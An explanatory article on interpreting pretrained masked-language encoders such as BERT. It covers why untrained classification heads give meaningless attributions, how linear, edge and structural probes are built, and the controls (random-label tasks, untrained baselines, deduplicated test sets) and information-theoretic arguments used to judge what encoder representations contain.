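# Interpreting a pretrained encoder that has no task classifier: what its representations contain and what a classifier would use

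## The pretrained encoder, its only output, and three meanings of use

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) that have been hidden in a text, using the tokens on both sides of each one. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), built at Google, is the best-known model of this kind. Most of its parameters are in the encoder, a stack of layers that turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and recomputes that vector at each layer. The vectors at a given layer are the model's representation of the text.

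Developers rarely want the hidden words for their own sake. They pretrain an encoder on unlabelled text, then add a small classifier and train it on labelled examples to sort reviews or find the names in a document. Between those two steps the model produces no class score, so nobody can explain which words made it label a review negative. Methods that assign each input word a share of a prediction need that score. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods for encoders, and its examples are a fake-news detector and a classifier of tweet sentiment, both of which already have classes to explain.

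A few encoders recur in the research. RoBERTa is BERT trained for longer, on more text and with a simpler objective (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019, *RoBERTa*). ESM-2 applies the method to proteins, with amino acids as tokens, and its versions run from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (*Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*). New encoders keep appearing, mainly because they process large volumes of text efficiently. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) released ModernBERT in two sizes, 149 and 395 million parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. It reports that encoder-based retrieval models then made up over half of the 100 most downloaded models on the Hugging Face hub, a large public library of models. *NeoMME* (2026) lists EuroBERT, mmBERT and Ettin among the newer relatives, and *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, October 2026)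 added another.

### From a hidden word to a probability

Devlin and colleagues illustrate the training with the sentence "my dog is hairy". Suppose the software picks the fourth word. The encoder receives "my dog is [MASK]", where [MASK] is a special token that marks a gap, and the network gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of filling it. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

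L = −log p(hairy | my dog is [MASK]).

If "hairy" gets a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9 (in natural logarithms), and if it gets 0.5, the loss is 0.7. A network that spread its probability evenly over BERT's 30,000 vocabulary items would have a loss of 10.3. A longer text has several hidden positions, and the loss is the sum of one such term for each. ESM-2 minimises the same sum over hidden amino acids.

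The gap's own vector starts out nearly empty. At the bottom of the network the model looks up a vector for the token [MASK] and adds one for its position (BERT adds a third, which marks the text segment). At that stage a gap in fourth place has the same vector whether the sentence concerns dogs or tax law. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of all tokens in the layer below. It does so through attention, a weighted mixing in which the weights depend on the vectors themselves. Attention is the only route by which "dog" can affect the gap. Gao and Callan (2021), in *Condenser*, write the process compactly:

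h⁰ = Embed(x), and hˡ = Transformerₗ(hˡ⁻¹) for each layer l.

The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, and its final vectors have 768 numbers each. The masked-word head, the output layer from pretraining, multiplies the gap's final vector by a matrix W with one row for each vocabulary item. This gives 30,000 scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities.

Ordinary text contains no [MASK] tokens, which makes it harder to study a masked-word encoder's vectors for ordinary text. BERT's training addresses this in part. It selects 15% of the tokens, replaces 80% of those with [MASK], swaps 10% for a random word ("my dog is apple") and leaves 10% unchanged. The network has to predict the original token in all three cases. Since any intact word might be a target, the encoder has to keep an informative vector at every position. Devlin and colleagues also tried using [MASK] for every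 selected token. On a task of finding names in text, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell by 0.5 points when they trained the encoder further on the task, and by 0.9 points when they kept it fixed. The effect is small but, as they expected, larger when the encoder cannot adapt.

### The [CLS] vector

BERT puts an extra token, [CLS], in front of every input. This token doesn't represent a word, but it passes through the layers like any other, and by convention a classifier uses its final vector as a summary of the whole text. Whether the vector summarises anything before the classifier is trained depends on whether the pretraining loss involves that vector.

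Besides predicting masked words, BERT was pretrained to predict from the [CLS] vector whether the second of two text segments followed the first or came from another document. Half the pairs were of each kind, and the final model reached 97% to 98% accuracy on this task. Devlin and colleagues still note in a footnote that the vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", because it had been trained only for this prediction.

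Later models, including ModernBERT, mostly dropped the sentence-pair objective. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa's task results were as good or slightly better without it. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing it lowered accuracy on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, from 88.4% to 84.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that this earlier experiment removed the loss term but kept the paired inputs. In a model without the objective, the loss is computed only at hidden positions, which never include [CLS], so the final [CLS] vector does not enter the loss. The [CLS] vectors at lower layers could still affect the loss, because other tokens can attend to them. Gao and Callan, drawing on an earlier analysis of BERT's attention, report that other tokens do not attend to [CLS] in most middle layers.

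Even training with a sentence-level objective seems to help little. *DeCLUTR* (2020) found that on SentEval, a collection of sentence-level tasks, [CLS] vectors from models with such an objective did no better than those from a model without one, and sometimes failed to beat a plain count of the words. An average over all the token vectors did better. But in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay attribute most of their Turkish encoder's deficit against an older BERT to two tasks that they consider known weak spots of models without the objective. The older model also has a different tokenizer and different training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. For an encoder like RoBERTa, failing to find a property in the final [CLS] vector is poor evidence that the encoder lacks it, because the token vectors may well carry it.

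### Masked-word head, probe and task head

Three kinds of predictor can take an encoder's vectors as input. The masked-word head comes with the model and was trained with it on unlabelled text. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains afterwards to predict some property, such as part of speech, while the encoder's weights stay frozen. A task head is an output layer that a developer trains on labelled examples because they want the predictions. In BERT, the task head is a matrix with one row per class and 768 columns, which multiplies the [CLS] vector. With two classes, it adds 1,536 new weights to the roughly 110 million pretrained ones, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them together.

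A linear probe and a task head can thus have the same formula, but they differ in whether the encoder's weights change during training. A probe is trained on a frozen encoder, so if it succeeds, the information was already in the representation, although the probe had to learn how to extract it. A fine-tuned classifier may succeed because the encoder acquired the necessary information during fine-tuning.

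Devlin and colleagues tested both fine-tuning and a frozen encoder on the task of finding names in text. Fine-tuning gave an F1 score of 96.4 on the development data. With the encoder frozen, the vectors of the top four layers together gave 96.1, and the last layer alone gave 94.9. So the frozen encoder held nearly everything the task required. However, the network on top was a two-layer recurrent network, which is a far stronger learner than a linear probe. It scored 91.0 from the input embeddings alone, before any encoder layer had added context, so the encoder's own contribution was the increase from 91.0 to 96.1.

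The masked-word head can also be used for classification. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) describes a version of the larger ModernBERT that classifies by filling in a masked word, with no added output layer. That model was first trained on a large set of written instructions, so it is no longer a purely pretrained encoder.

### Class scores from random weights

Common software will return class scores from an encoder that has never learned any classes. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, one line of code loads BERT's pretrained weights into an object called AutoModelForSequenceClassification, which runs without error and gives each class a score for any text. Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning a model with the Trainer API* explains that the scores come from a new head with random weights, which the library attaches after discarding the pretraining head. The library prints a warning when it does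 this. HyunggyuJang posted a copy in *"Some weights of BertForSequenceClassification were not initialized" warning when using with sentence_transformer*. It lists the classifier's weight and bias as newly initialised and adds, "You should probably TRAIN this model on a down-stream task". A forum reply in *Is "Some weights of the model were not used" warning normal* says the model is "not usable for inference directly".

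Suppose someone carries on regardless and computes which words of a review raise the "positive" score. Write c for the [CLS] vector and w₁ and w₂ for the two rows of the new matrix. Leaving the bias aside, the gap between the two class scores is

c · (w₁ − w₂),

which measures how far c lies along a random direction. An attribution method will report, correctly, which words move c along that direction. The resulting picture may even look reasonable, because c comes from a trained encoder and does vary with the content of the text. But only chance connects the direction to the word "positive". Loading the model again with a different random seed gives another direction and, in general, other important words. This is also a cheap way to catch the mistake. The pretrained weights are identical on every load, so with dropout switched off any change in the explanation comes from the new ones.

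The mistake is easy to make. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* calls the warning "completely normal", which is true for someone about to train the head. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to version 5 of the library, loads one pretrained text generator under three task classes and does not mention that any head might need training.

### Decodable by a probe, used by a named predictor

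In their work on Turkish, Yılmaz and colleagues trained an encoder only to fill gaps in text, froze it, and fitted linear probes to its representations. One probe sorted product reviews, a standard source of sentiment data, into two classes with 80.75% accuracy. Another sorted news items into five categories with 97.39% accuracy. On a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, a probe reached only 48.53%, compared with 33% for guessing among equally common classes. The encoder had seen no labels for any of these tasks.

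An encoder may pick up sentiment because it helps predict masked words. In "the kettle leaked from the first day and I am very [MASK]", a vector that encodes the complaint lets the masked-word head assign a higher probability to "disappointed" than to "pleased". This is a plausible explanation of how the information got there and what it is for, but the probe's accuracy does not test it.

A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the representation better than a stated baseline. It is used if changing this information in the representation changes the output of a named predictor. A property can be decodable without being used. For example, if one coordinate of a final vector holds sentiment and the column of W that multiplies it contains only zeros, a probe can recover sentiment perfectly, but changing the coordinate does not change the word probabilities. Real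 heads are less clear-cut, but they also weight directions unequally. Park and colleagues found that the masked-word head of an encoder trained with 6% of tokens hidden concentrates its effect in fewer directions than that of an encoder trained with 50% hidden. A probe may therefore easily recover information along a weakly weighted direction even though that information hardly affects the predicted word.

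The masked-word head predicts the word for a gap using only the final vector at that gap. If a probe finds sentiment in the final [CLS] vector, the head doesn't use that copy to fill the gap, no matter how accurate the probe is. The prediction may still use sentiment that reaches the gap by another path.

The claim "the model uses sentiment" is incomplete until it names the predictor. If the predictor is the masked-word head, the claim is about the network as it stands. To test it, researchers can edit the representations so that a probe can no longer find sentiment (erasure), then check whether the word probabilities change. The answer can vary between gaps in the same sentence. Sentiment should matter for the gap after "I am very" and hardly at all for a gap in "from the first [MASK]".

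If the predictor is the probe, the claim is true almost by construction, because a researcher trained the probe to predict sentiment, and it shows nothing about what the rest of the network does. Researchers have long risked confusing this sense of "use" with another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) look back on the probing work of 2016 to 2019, which catalogued a great deal of information in networks, and still urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of that information.

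A claim about what a classifier will use before it has been trained is a prediction, and the encoder alone does not determine whether it is correct. Suppose a shop wants to sort reviews by product, and most of the kettle reviews in its training data are complaints. Sentiment then helps to predict "kettle", so the classifier may rely on it. Sentiment would be a spurious feature here, because it does not determine which product a review is about. Another shop with a more even mix of reviews could start from the same encoder and get a classifier that ignores sentiment.

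Park and colleagues also found direct evidence that what helps the masked-word head need not help a later classifier. They trained encoders of 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens and fine-tuned copies saved along the way. The masked-word loss kept falling throughout, but the fine-tuned copies' scores on GLUE, a standard set of English classification tasks, and SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Hiding fewer tokens during training produced better classifiers, while hiding more improved search. UltraBERT therefore has two masked-word heads, one for texts with 5% of tokens hidden and one for texts with 50%. For a model like that, "used by the masked-word head" is ambiguous unless it specifies which head.

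## Training a probe on frozen representations, and the controls it needs

Researchers still train probes much as they did in 2019. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the score. A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may depend more on those examples than on the encoder.

### From labelled words to a score

To probe for part of speech, for example, a researcher needs text in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. A common choice for English is the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text with 45 such labels. The researcher runs each sentence through the frozen encoder and stores every word's vector at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier on some of the sentences to predict each word's label from its vector, and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences.

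For a word with vector h, a linear probe computes

p(y | h) = softmax(A h + b),

where A has one row per label and b has one number per label. Each row of A is a direction in the representation space, and a label's score depends on how far h lies along its direction. Training adjusts A and b to reduce −log p(correct label), the same kind of loss as in masked-word training, but leaves the encoder alone. With 45 labels and BERT's 768-number vectors, the probe has 34,605 parameters. The usual nonlinear alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer:

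p(y | h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h)),

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. With 1,000 hidden units it has about 813,000 parameters. A linear probe does not even need gradual training. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, computed theirs in one step by regularised linear regression, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the vectors, Y the labels, and λ penalises large weights.

The researcher also has to decide which vector represents the word, because BERT splits rare words into several tokens. Li and Subramani used the last token's vector, while Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the vectors of the word's tokens. For a property of a whole text, the choice is between [CLS], which pretraining may have left uninformative, and an average over all tokens. But when a probe receives a mixture of all the words,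 Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) point out in *What do you learn from context?*, nobody can tell whether the information came from the relevant word or from elsewhere in the sentence.

The choice of layer can change the conclusion. Tenney and colleagues compared two inputs to the same probes. One was BERT's top layer joined to the input embeddings. The other was a weighted sum of all layers,

h = s₀h⁰ + s₁h¹ + … + s_L h^L,

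whose weights the probe learned for each task. For the 12-layer BERT the average F1 score rose from 84.8 with the top layer to 86.3 with the sum. For the 24-layer version it rose from 84.2 to 87.3. Someone who had looked only at the top layer would have ranked the larger model slightly below the smaller one.

### Seventeen tasks with a linear probe

*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, by Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), was the broadest early survey (this is a different Liu from RoBERTa's). They trained linear probes on every layer of several encoders for seventeen English tasks, including identifying parts of speech, names, grammatical errors and the meanings of prepositions. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on GloVe vectors, which are static embeddings that give a word the same vector in every sentence.

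On ten scores with earlier systems to compare against, linear probes averaged 84.1 on the best layers of the smaller BERT and 59.9 on GloVe. The best earlier systems without pretraining, many of them carefully built for a single task, averaged 83.4. For finding grammatical errors, the BERT probe scored 43.3, compared with 39.8 for the best earlier system and 14.9 for GloVe. The BERT probe was much weaker than the best earlier system at recognising names, scoring 82.7 against 91.4. In BERT and other transformers, the best layer varied with the task but was usually near the middle, and a weighted sum of layers beat the best single layer on most tasks.

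A linear probe can score low because the vector lacks the information, or because the information is there in a form that a linear map can't extract. To separate these explanations for their low scores, Liu, Gardner and colleagues replaced the linear probe with two stronger probes with nearly the same number of parameters. One was an MLP, which still received a single word's vector. The other added a small recurrent network before the linear layer. This network read the words in order, so the probe could gather information from other words. They tested both on ELMo, a 2018 encoder built from recurrent networks.

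For grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the MLP 47.5 and the recurrent probe 48.9. The MLP's extra capacity produced nearly all of the improvement, so the word's own vector held most of what the task needed. On a second task, naming the type of phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's syntax tree, the same probes scored 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0. The recurrent probe's larger gain over the MLP here suggests that some of the necessary information was missing from the word's own vector and had to come from its neighbours. A low linear score on its own therefore does not show that an encoder lacks a property.

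### Edge probing: relations between stretches of text

Many properties belong to a phrase or a pair of phrases. In "Mary pushed John", the label "agent" describes how "Mary" relates to "pushed". Tenney and colleagues built a single probe design for such properties. They called it edge probing because each label applies to an edge between two spans of text, or to one span in tasks such as naming a phrase type.

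The probe receives only the vectors inside the marked spans. It first forms a weighted average of each span's vectors, with weights that it learns. It then joins the averages and passes them through a small MLP, which gives every possible label its own probability. Since no vector from outside the spans reaches the probe, anything it picks up about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors inside them. To measure how much context adds, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on BERT's input embeddings, which contain no context at all. These are F1 scores for the smaller BERT, with the weighted sum of layers:

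| Task | Input embeddings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Type of phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| Type of named entity | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Semantic role (agent, purpose and so on) | 75.4 | 91.3 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Relation between two nouns (such as cause and effect) | 57.4 | 82.0 |
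| Pronouns that require reasoning to resolve | 54.3 | 54.9 |

A probe on the input embeddings alone scores 88.4 on part of speech and 90.9 on entities, so a score in the nineties on either task is weaker evidence of contextual information than it appears. Context helps most where the label depends on how words combine. It adds almost nothing on hard pronoun cases, such as whether "they" refers to the characters or the audience.

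A large gain over the embeddings can also come from something simpler than the property being tested. On the noun-relation task, Tenney and colleagues added an unordered record of the words in the sentence to the baseline for ELMo. This recovered more than 70% of the gain from the full encoder, probably because a word like "caused" reveals the relation. Across all tasks, letting the baseline combine each word with one neighbour on either side closed 72% of the gap to ELMo, and two neighbours closed 79%, so much of the contextual information the probes found was about the nearest few words.

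### The structural probe: a syntax tree as distances

Hewitt and Manning tested a much narrower hypothesis about how an encoder might store syntax. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" but four links from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link from "was". The pairwise distances determine which words are linked, because linked words are exactly those at distance 1.

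The hypothesis is that one linear map B turns the encoder's vectors into points whose squared distances match the tree distances:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_tree(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |,

where s runs over the training sentences and |s| is a sentence's length. Hewitt and Manning squared the vector distance because it worked better in practice. To score a new sentence, they connected its words by the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many of the true links this tree contained.

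On the Penn Treebank, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links from layer 7 of the smaller BERT and 82.5% from layer 15 of the larger one. Linking every word to the next one recovers 48.9%. The strongest baseline, a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, reached 59.8%. A related probe, trained so that a vector's squared length after the map matches the word's depth in the tree, identified the root of the sentence 88.0% of the time for the smaller BERT and 64.4% for the random network. Accuracy stopped improving once the map B had 64 to 128 rows, far fewer than the 768 or 1,024 numbers in each vector.

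This is stronger evidence about the form of the information than an edge-probing score, because the same map has to place every pair of words in every sentence correctly. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network would parse better from the same vectors, but its success would tell us less about how those vectors are organised.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on 32 older and newer models, including encoders. They first subtracted each word's input embedding from its vector to reduce the influence of word meaning. For most models, the best layer was in the first half of the network. The recovered distances may not be purely syntactic. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that structural probes rely on cues such as how far apart two words are in the sentence. The 48.9% obtained by linking neighbouring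 words shows how much such a cue could contribute.

### Random labels for every word

A probe can score well on part of speech even if the encoder's vectors contain little more than each word's identity, because most words have one usual tag. If the vector for "walk" identifies the word, the probe can memorize from its labelled training data that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains.

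Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do this. They made up a control task by drawing a random tag for every distinct word and giving that tag to each of its occurrences. "Kettle" might be an adverb throughout the corpus. They drew the tags in proportion to the real ones, so the two tasks had similar label frequencies. Nothing about English helps with the control task, and a probe can only do well by identifying the word and recalling its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

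selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent, were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The probes reach nearly the same accuracy on part of speech. But the large MLP learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents part of speech. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training, did not reliably improve selectivity, though it was then the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity.

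The linear probe and the large MLP also made different errors. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the treebank tags "Systems" as a singular proper noun, but the MLP tended to tag such words as plural. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP itself combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name.

Choosing the most selective probe can miss information that is stored in a nonlinear form. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP reached 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random version of the task. Some of the extra 3.3 points may be real syntactic information that the bilinear probe can't extract, but selectivity doesn't measure how much.

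Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe on both part-of-speech tagging and the control task. The first layer's higher accuracy therefore may not mean that it represents part of speech better.

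Their main result has held up on newer models. Li and Subramani repeated the test on 25 models, including BERT, the later encoder DeBERTa V3 and several large text generators, and found linear probes more selective than MLPs at early, middle and late layers. For inflection (whether a word is plural, past tense and so on), linear accuracy in English stayed between about 90% and 100% at every layer, and selectivity across models and languages was 40 to 60 points. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that MLP probes on BERT and on versions of Llama adapted to read in both directions also did much worse on random labels in all five tasks.

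Selectivity is less informative when a property depends almost entirely on which word it is, as the random labels do. Li and Subramani's other property, a word's dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked"), is an example. Accuracy was high in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. They take this to mean that surface correlations produced most of the accuracy. However, a probe can do well on both the real and the random labels by recognising the word, so the two accuracies can differ little, whatever the encoder has learned.

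*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the reasoning behind control tasks. Its probe, which prompts a language model for the answer, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap was the smallest in the comparison, so the probe was the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. The paper concludes that random labels do not isolate what the probe itself has learned, because the representation can also help the probe predict them.

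Hewitt and Liang's figures show that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. For the same linear probe, control accuracy (accuracy minus selectivity) is 75.7% on an untrained recurrent network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Control accuracy therefore also reflects how easily a probe can identify the word from the vector. Selectivity is still informative, but it describes the combination of probe and representation. High selectivity shows that memorising word by word does not explain the score. It does not rule out other shortcuts, so it does not establish Barez and colleagues' stronger claim that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

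A control has to match the shortcut available to the probe. Assigning random labels to words does not suit a sentiment probe on whole reviews, because reviews seldom repeat and the probe can't succeed by memorizing a label for each one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether copying an internal state into a text generator will make it recover the right answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps position predictive but removes any link between individual states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.284 for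 one model and 0.263 for the other in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. For sentiment, a researcher could likewise shuffle the labels among reviews of the same product, to check that the probe isn't relying on some products having worse reviews than others.

### Majority, static and untrained baselines

Besides control tasks, which change only the labels, the other standard check is to keep the original labels but replace the encoder with a baseline whose representations should contain less information.

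The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) note in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that the answer is "no" for 78.3% of the pairs in one standard test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, so a probe with 78% accuracy there may have learned nothing. Static embeddings are a tougher comparison because they show how well a probe can do from the words without context. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, a 2025 study of phrases built like "day by day", used them alongside control classifiers for this reason.

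An encoder with the same architecture but random weights, given the same text, is a baseline for the effect of pretraining. A probe can often recover a word and some of its neighbours from this encoder's vectors, because random layers mix the input but don't necessarily erase the information in it. Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word level with random ones and still improved clearly on the context-free baseline. The learned weights accounted for a little over 70% of ELMo's total gain from context, and the rest came from the architecture alone.

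What the comparison measures depends on which weights are randomised. That version of ELMo kept its pretrained word vectors, so the comparison isolates what the upper layers learned. Liu, Gardner and colleagues instead used an ELMo with no training at all, which measures the effect of pretraining as a whole, including what the model learned about individual words. The untrained model's first recurrent layer averaged 39.3 across their tasks, compared with 79.1 for the pretrained model and 60.6 for GloVe.

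Sentiment probes are vulnerable to the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the token vectors. A simple probe trained on these averages predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. The paper recommends treating the untrained network as a null hypothesis, so a finding counts only if the trained network scores higher than randomised copies would. Under such a test, some probing findings disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially. The paper also suggests narrower comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers or using a half-trained copy, to find where or when a property appeared.

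A baseline of untrained networks needs more than one random copy. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) trained probes on models of brain recordings and found that two random copies of the same network differed in score by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. The differences between pretrained and random models were often no larger. On sleep staging, three of the six models did at least as well with random weights as with pretrained ones. Pretraining usually helped more in *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026), which tested for 78 molecular substructures. Most of its eight pretrained models clearly beat both the untrained models and always guessing the majority label, but the newest model did much worse in its lower layers. Results from one domain are therefore weak evidence about another, and a researcher with a new encoder has to run the baseline again.

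Random vectors are a much weaker control than an untrained encoder. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compared a probe trained on BERT's vectors to classify time, space, causality and character in fiction with one trained on random vectors of the same variance. The random vectors are unrelated to the text, so a probe can't use them to identify words from its training data. Outperforming this control shows that BERT's vectors carry some information about the labels, but that information could be just the identity of the word, which an untrained BERT would also preserve.

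### Repeated words in the test data

Early studies found that probes on random encoders were sometimes nearly as accurate as probes on trained ones. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that trained and untrained recurrent networks gave almost the same part-of-speech accuracy, and that the trained ones were clearly better only when the probe had less training data. Some researchers concluded that a probe's accuracy mostly reflected its own ability to learn the task. Ray Choudhury and Kalra offered another explanation, that the test sets reward memorising.

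They examined 17 datasets from the edge-probing literature and counted the test items that a simple lookup could solve because the same word or phrase appears in the training data with only one label. By their count, such items make up 98% of one part-of-speech test set, 71% of one named-entity set and 37% of a coreference set, but only 3% of the noun-relation set. They then trained linear and MLP probes on the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa and of randomly initialised copies, and tested them again without those items.

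Removing the lookup items reduced the random encoders' accuracy more than the pretrained encoders' in 11 of the 17 datasets. For part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, the reported drops imply that an MLP probe originally scored about 97% on BERT and 83% on the random copy. Without the lookup items, it scored 84% and 49%, so the gap grew from 14 points to 35. After the same removal, a linear probe that named the grammatical relation between two words in a treebank of English web text scored 69% on BERT and 33% on the random copy.

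These figures support the claim that repetition hides much of the difference between trained and random encoders. They also show that, for BERT, the difference was already visible in the full test set. The filter disadvantages random encoders almost by design, since it removes the items they are best able to solve. The filtered score measures how well a probe does when lookup fails and does not estimate accuracy on ordinary text.

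Filtering did not separate pretrained from random encoders on every task. In detecting whether any grammatical link exists between two words, the choice of probe mattered more than the dataset. On the Penn Treebank version of this task, a linear probe scored 64.5% on pretrained BERT and 63.1% on random BERT, and for RoBERTa the random copy scored slightly higher. An MLP probe scored 87% on pretrained BERT and 80% on random BERT. Whether two words are linked depends on how their vectors relate to each other, and a linear probe on their average is poorly suited to detecting that. The structural probe, which uses differences between vectors, found far more syntax in BERT.

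Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple probes on cleaned data may often make more elaborate measures, such as codelength, unnecessary. They limit this conclusion to the datasets they studied, most of which are large, and they offer no automatic way to clean a new dataset. Anyone building a new probing dataset can avoid part of the problem by making sure no word appears in both the training and test sets.

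### What a controlled score supports

In the earlier result on grammatical relations, a linear probe on BERT's top layer correctly classifies 69% of the word pairs whose relation the training data does not determine, compared with 33% for the same architecture with random weights. A researcher can conclude that pretraining made information about grammatical relations linearly decodable from that layer, beyond what the probe could look up. This conclusion is limited to this treebank and this way of averaging two word vectors. Hewitt and Manning's evidence is a little weaker on this point because their random baseline was a recurrent network, not an untrained BERT, so it is unclear how much of BERT's 20-point lead over that baseline comes from architecture and how much from pretraining.

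A probe for grammatical relations might rely on a correlated property, such as word order. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) addresses this problem by reversing the probe. It predicts the encoder's vectors from a set of known features, then removes one feature and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. Removing a feature that only duplicates the others makes little difference, even if an ordinary probe could decode that feature perfectly. The study applied this method to RoBERTa, ModernBERT and speech models.

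Even with controls, a probe's score does not show that the masked-word head uses the information. Agarwal and colleagues found no reliable link between how well structural probes performed on a model and how often the model scored grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones.

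## Measuring how much of a property a representation makes available

A controlled probe can show that a property is decodable, but researchers also want to know how much of the property a representation makes available, so that they can compare layers and encoders. Accuracy is a poor measure of this, as the control experiments show. Mutual information is the standard measure in information theory of how much one variable reveals about another, but it implies that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does.

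### Mutual information and the raw sentence

Let T be a property such as a word's part of speech. Its entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state it. The mutual information between T and a representation R is the part of this uncertainty that disappears for someone who knows R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing should be understood as an attempt to estimate this quantity. They then applied the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which no calculation on a variable can increase its mutual information with another variable. BERT calculates its vectors from the sentence S. If no two sentences get the same vectors, an inverse function can also calculate the sentence from the vectors, so the inequality applies in both directions:

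I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)),

I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The two quantities must therefore be equal. This assumes only that different sentences have different vectors. The assumption is mild if rounding is ignored, because there are countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. Pimentel and colleagues note that even random vectors would almost certainly be unique. By this measure, a trained BERT, an untrained BERT and an arbitrary code for sentences are equally informative.

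Any probe's average loss on new data gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property, and a lower loss gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, and that there is no real difference between a representation encoding a task and a probe learning it. They accepted the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the encoder.

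Their own experiments show that real probes measure something else. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, static embeddings built from pieces of each word's spelling. For each of 11 languages, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. In English, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In Turkish, 0.23 bits remained with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. BERT left less entropy than fastText in only five languages.

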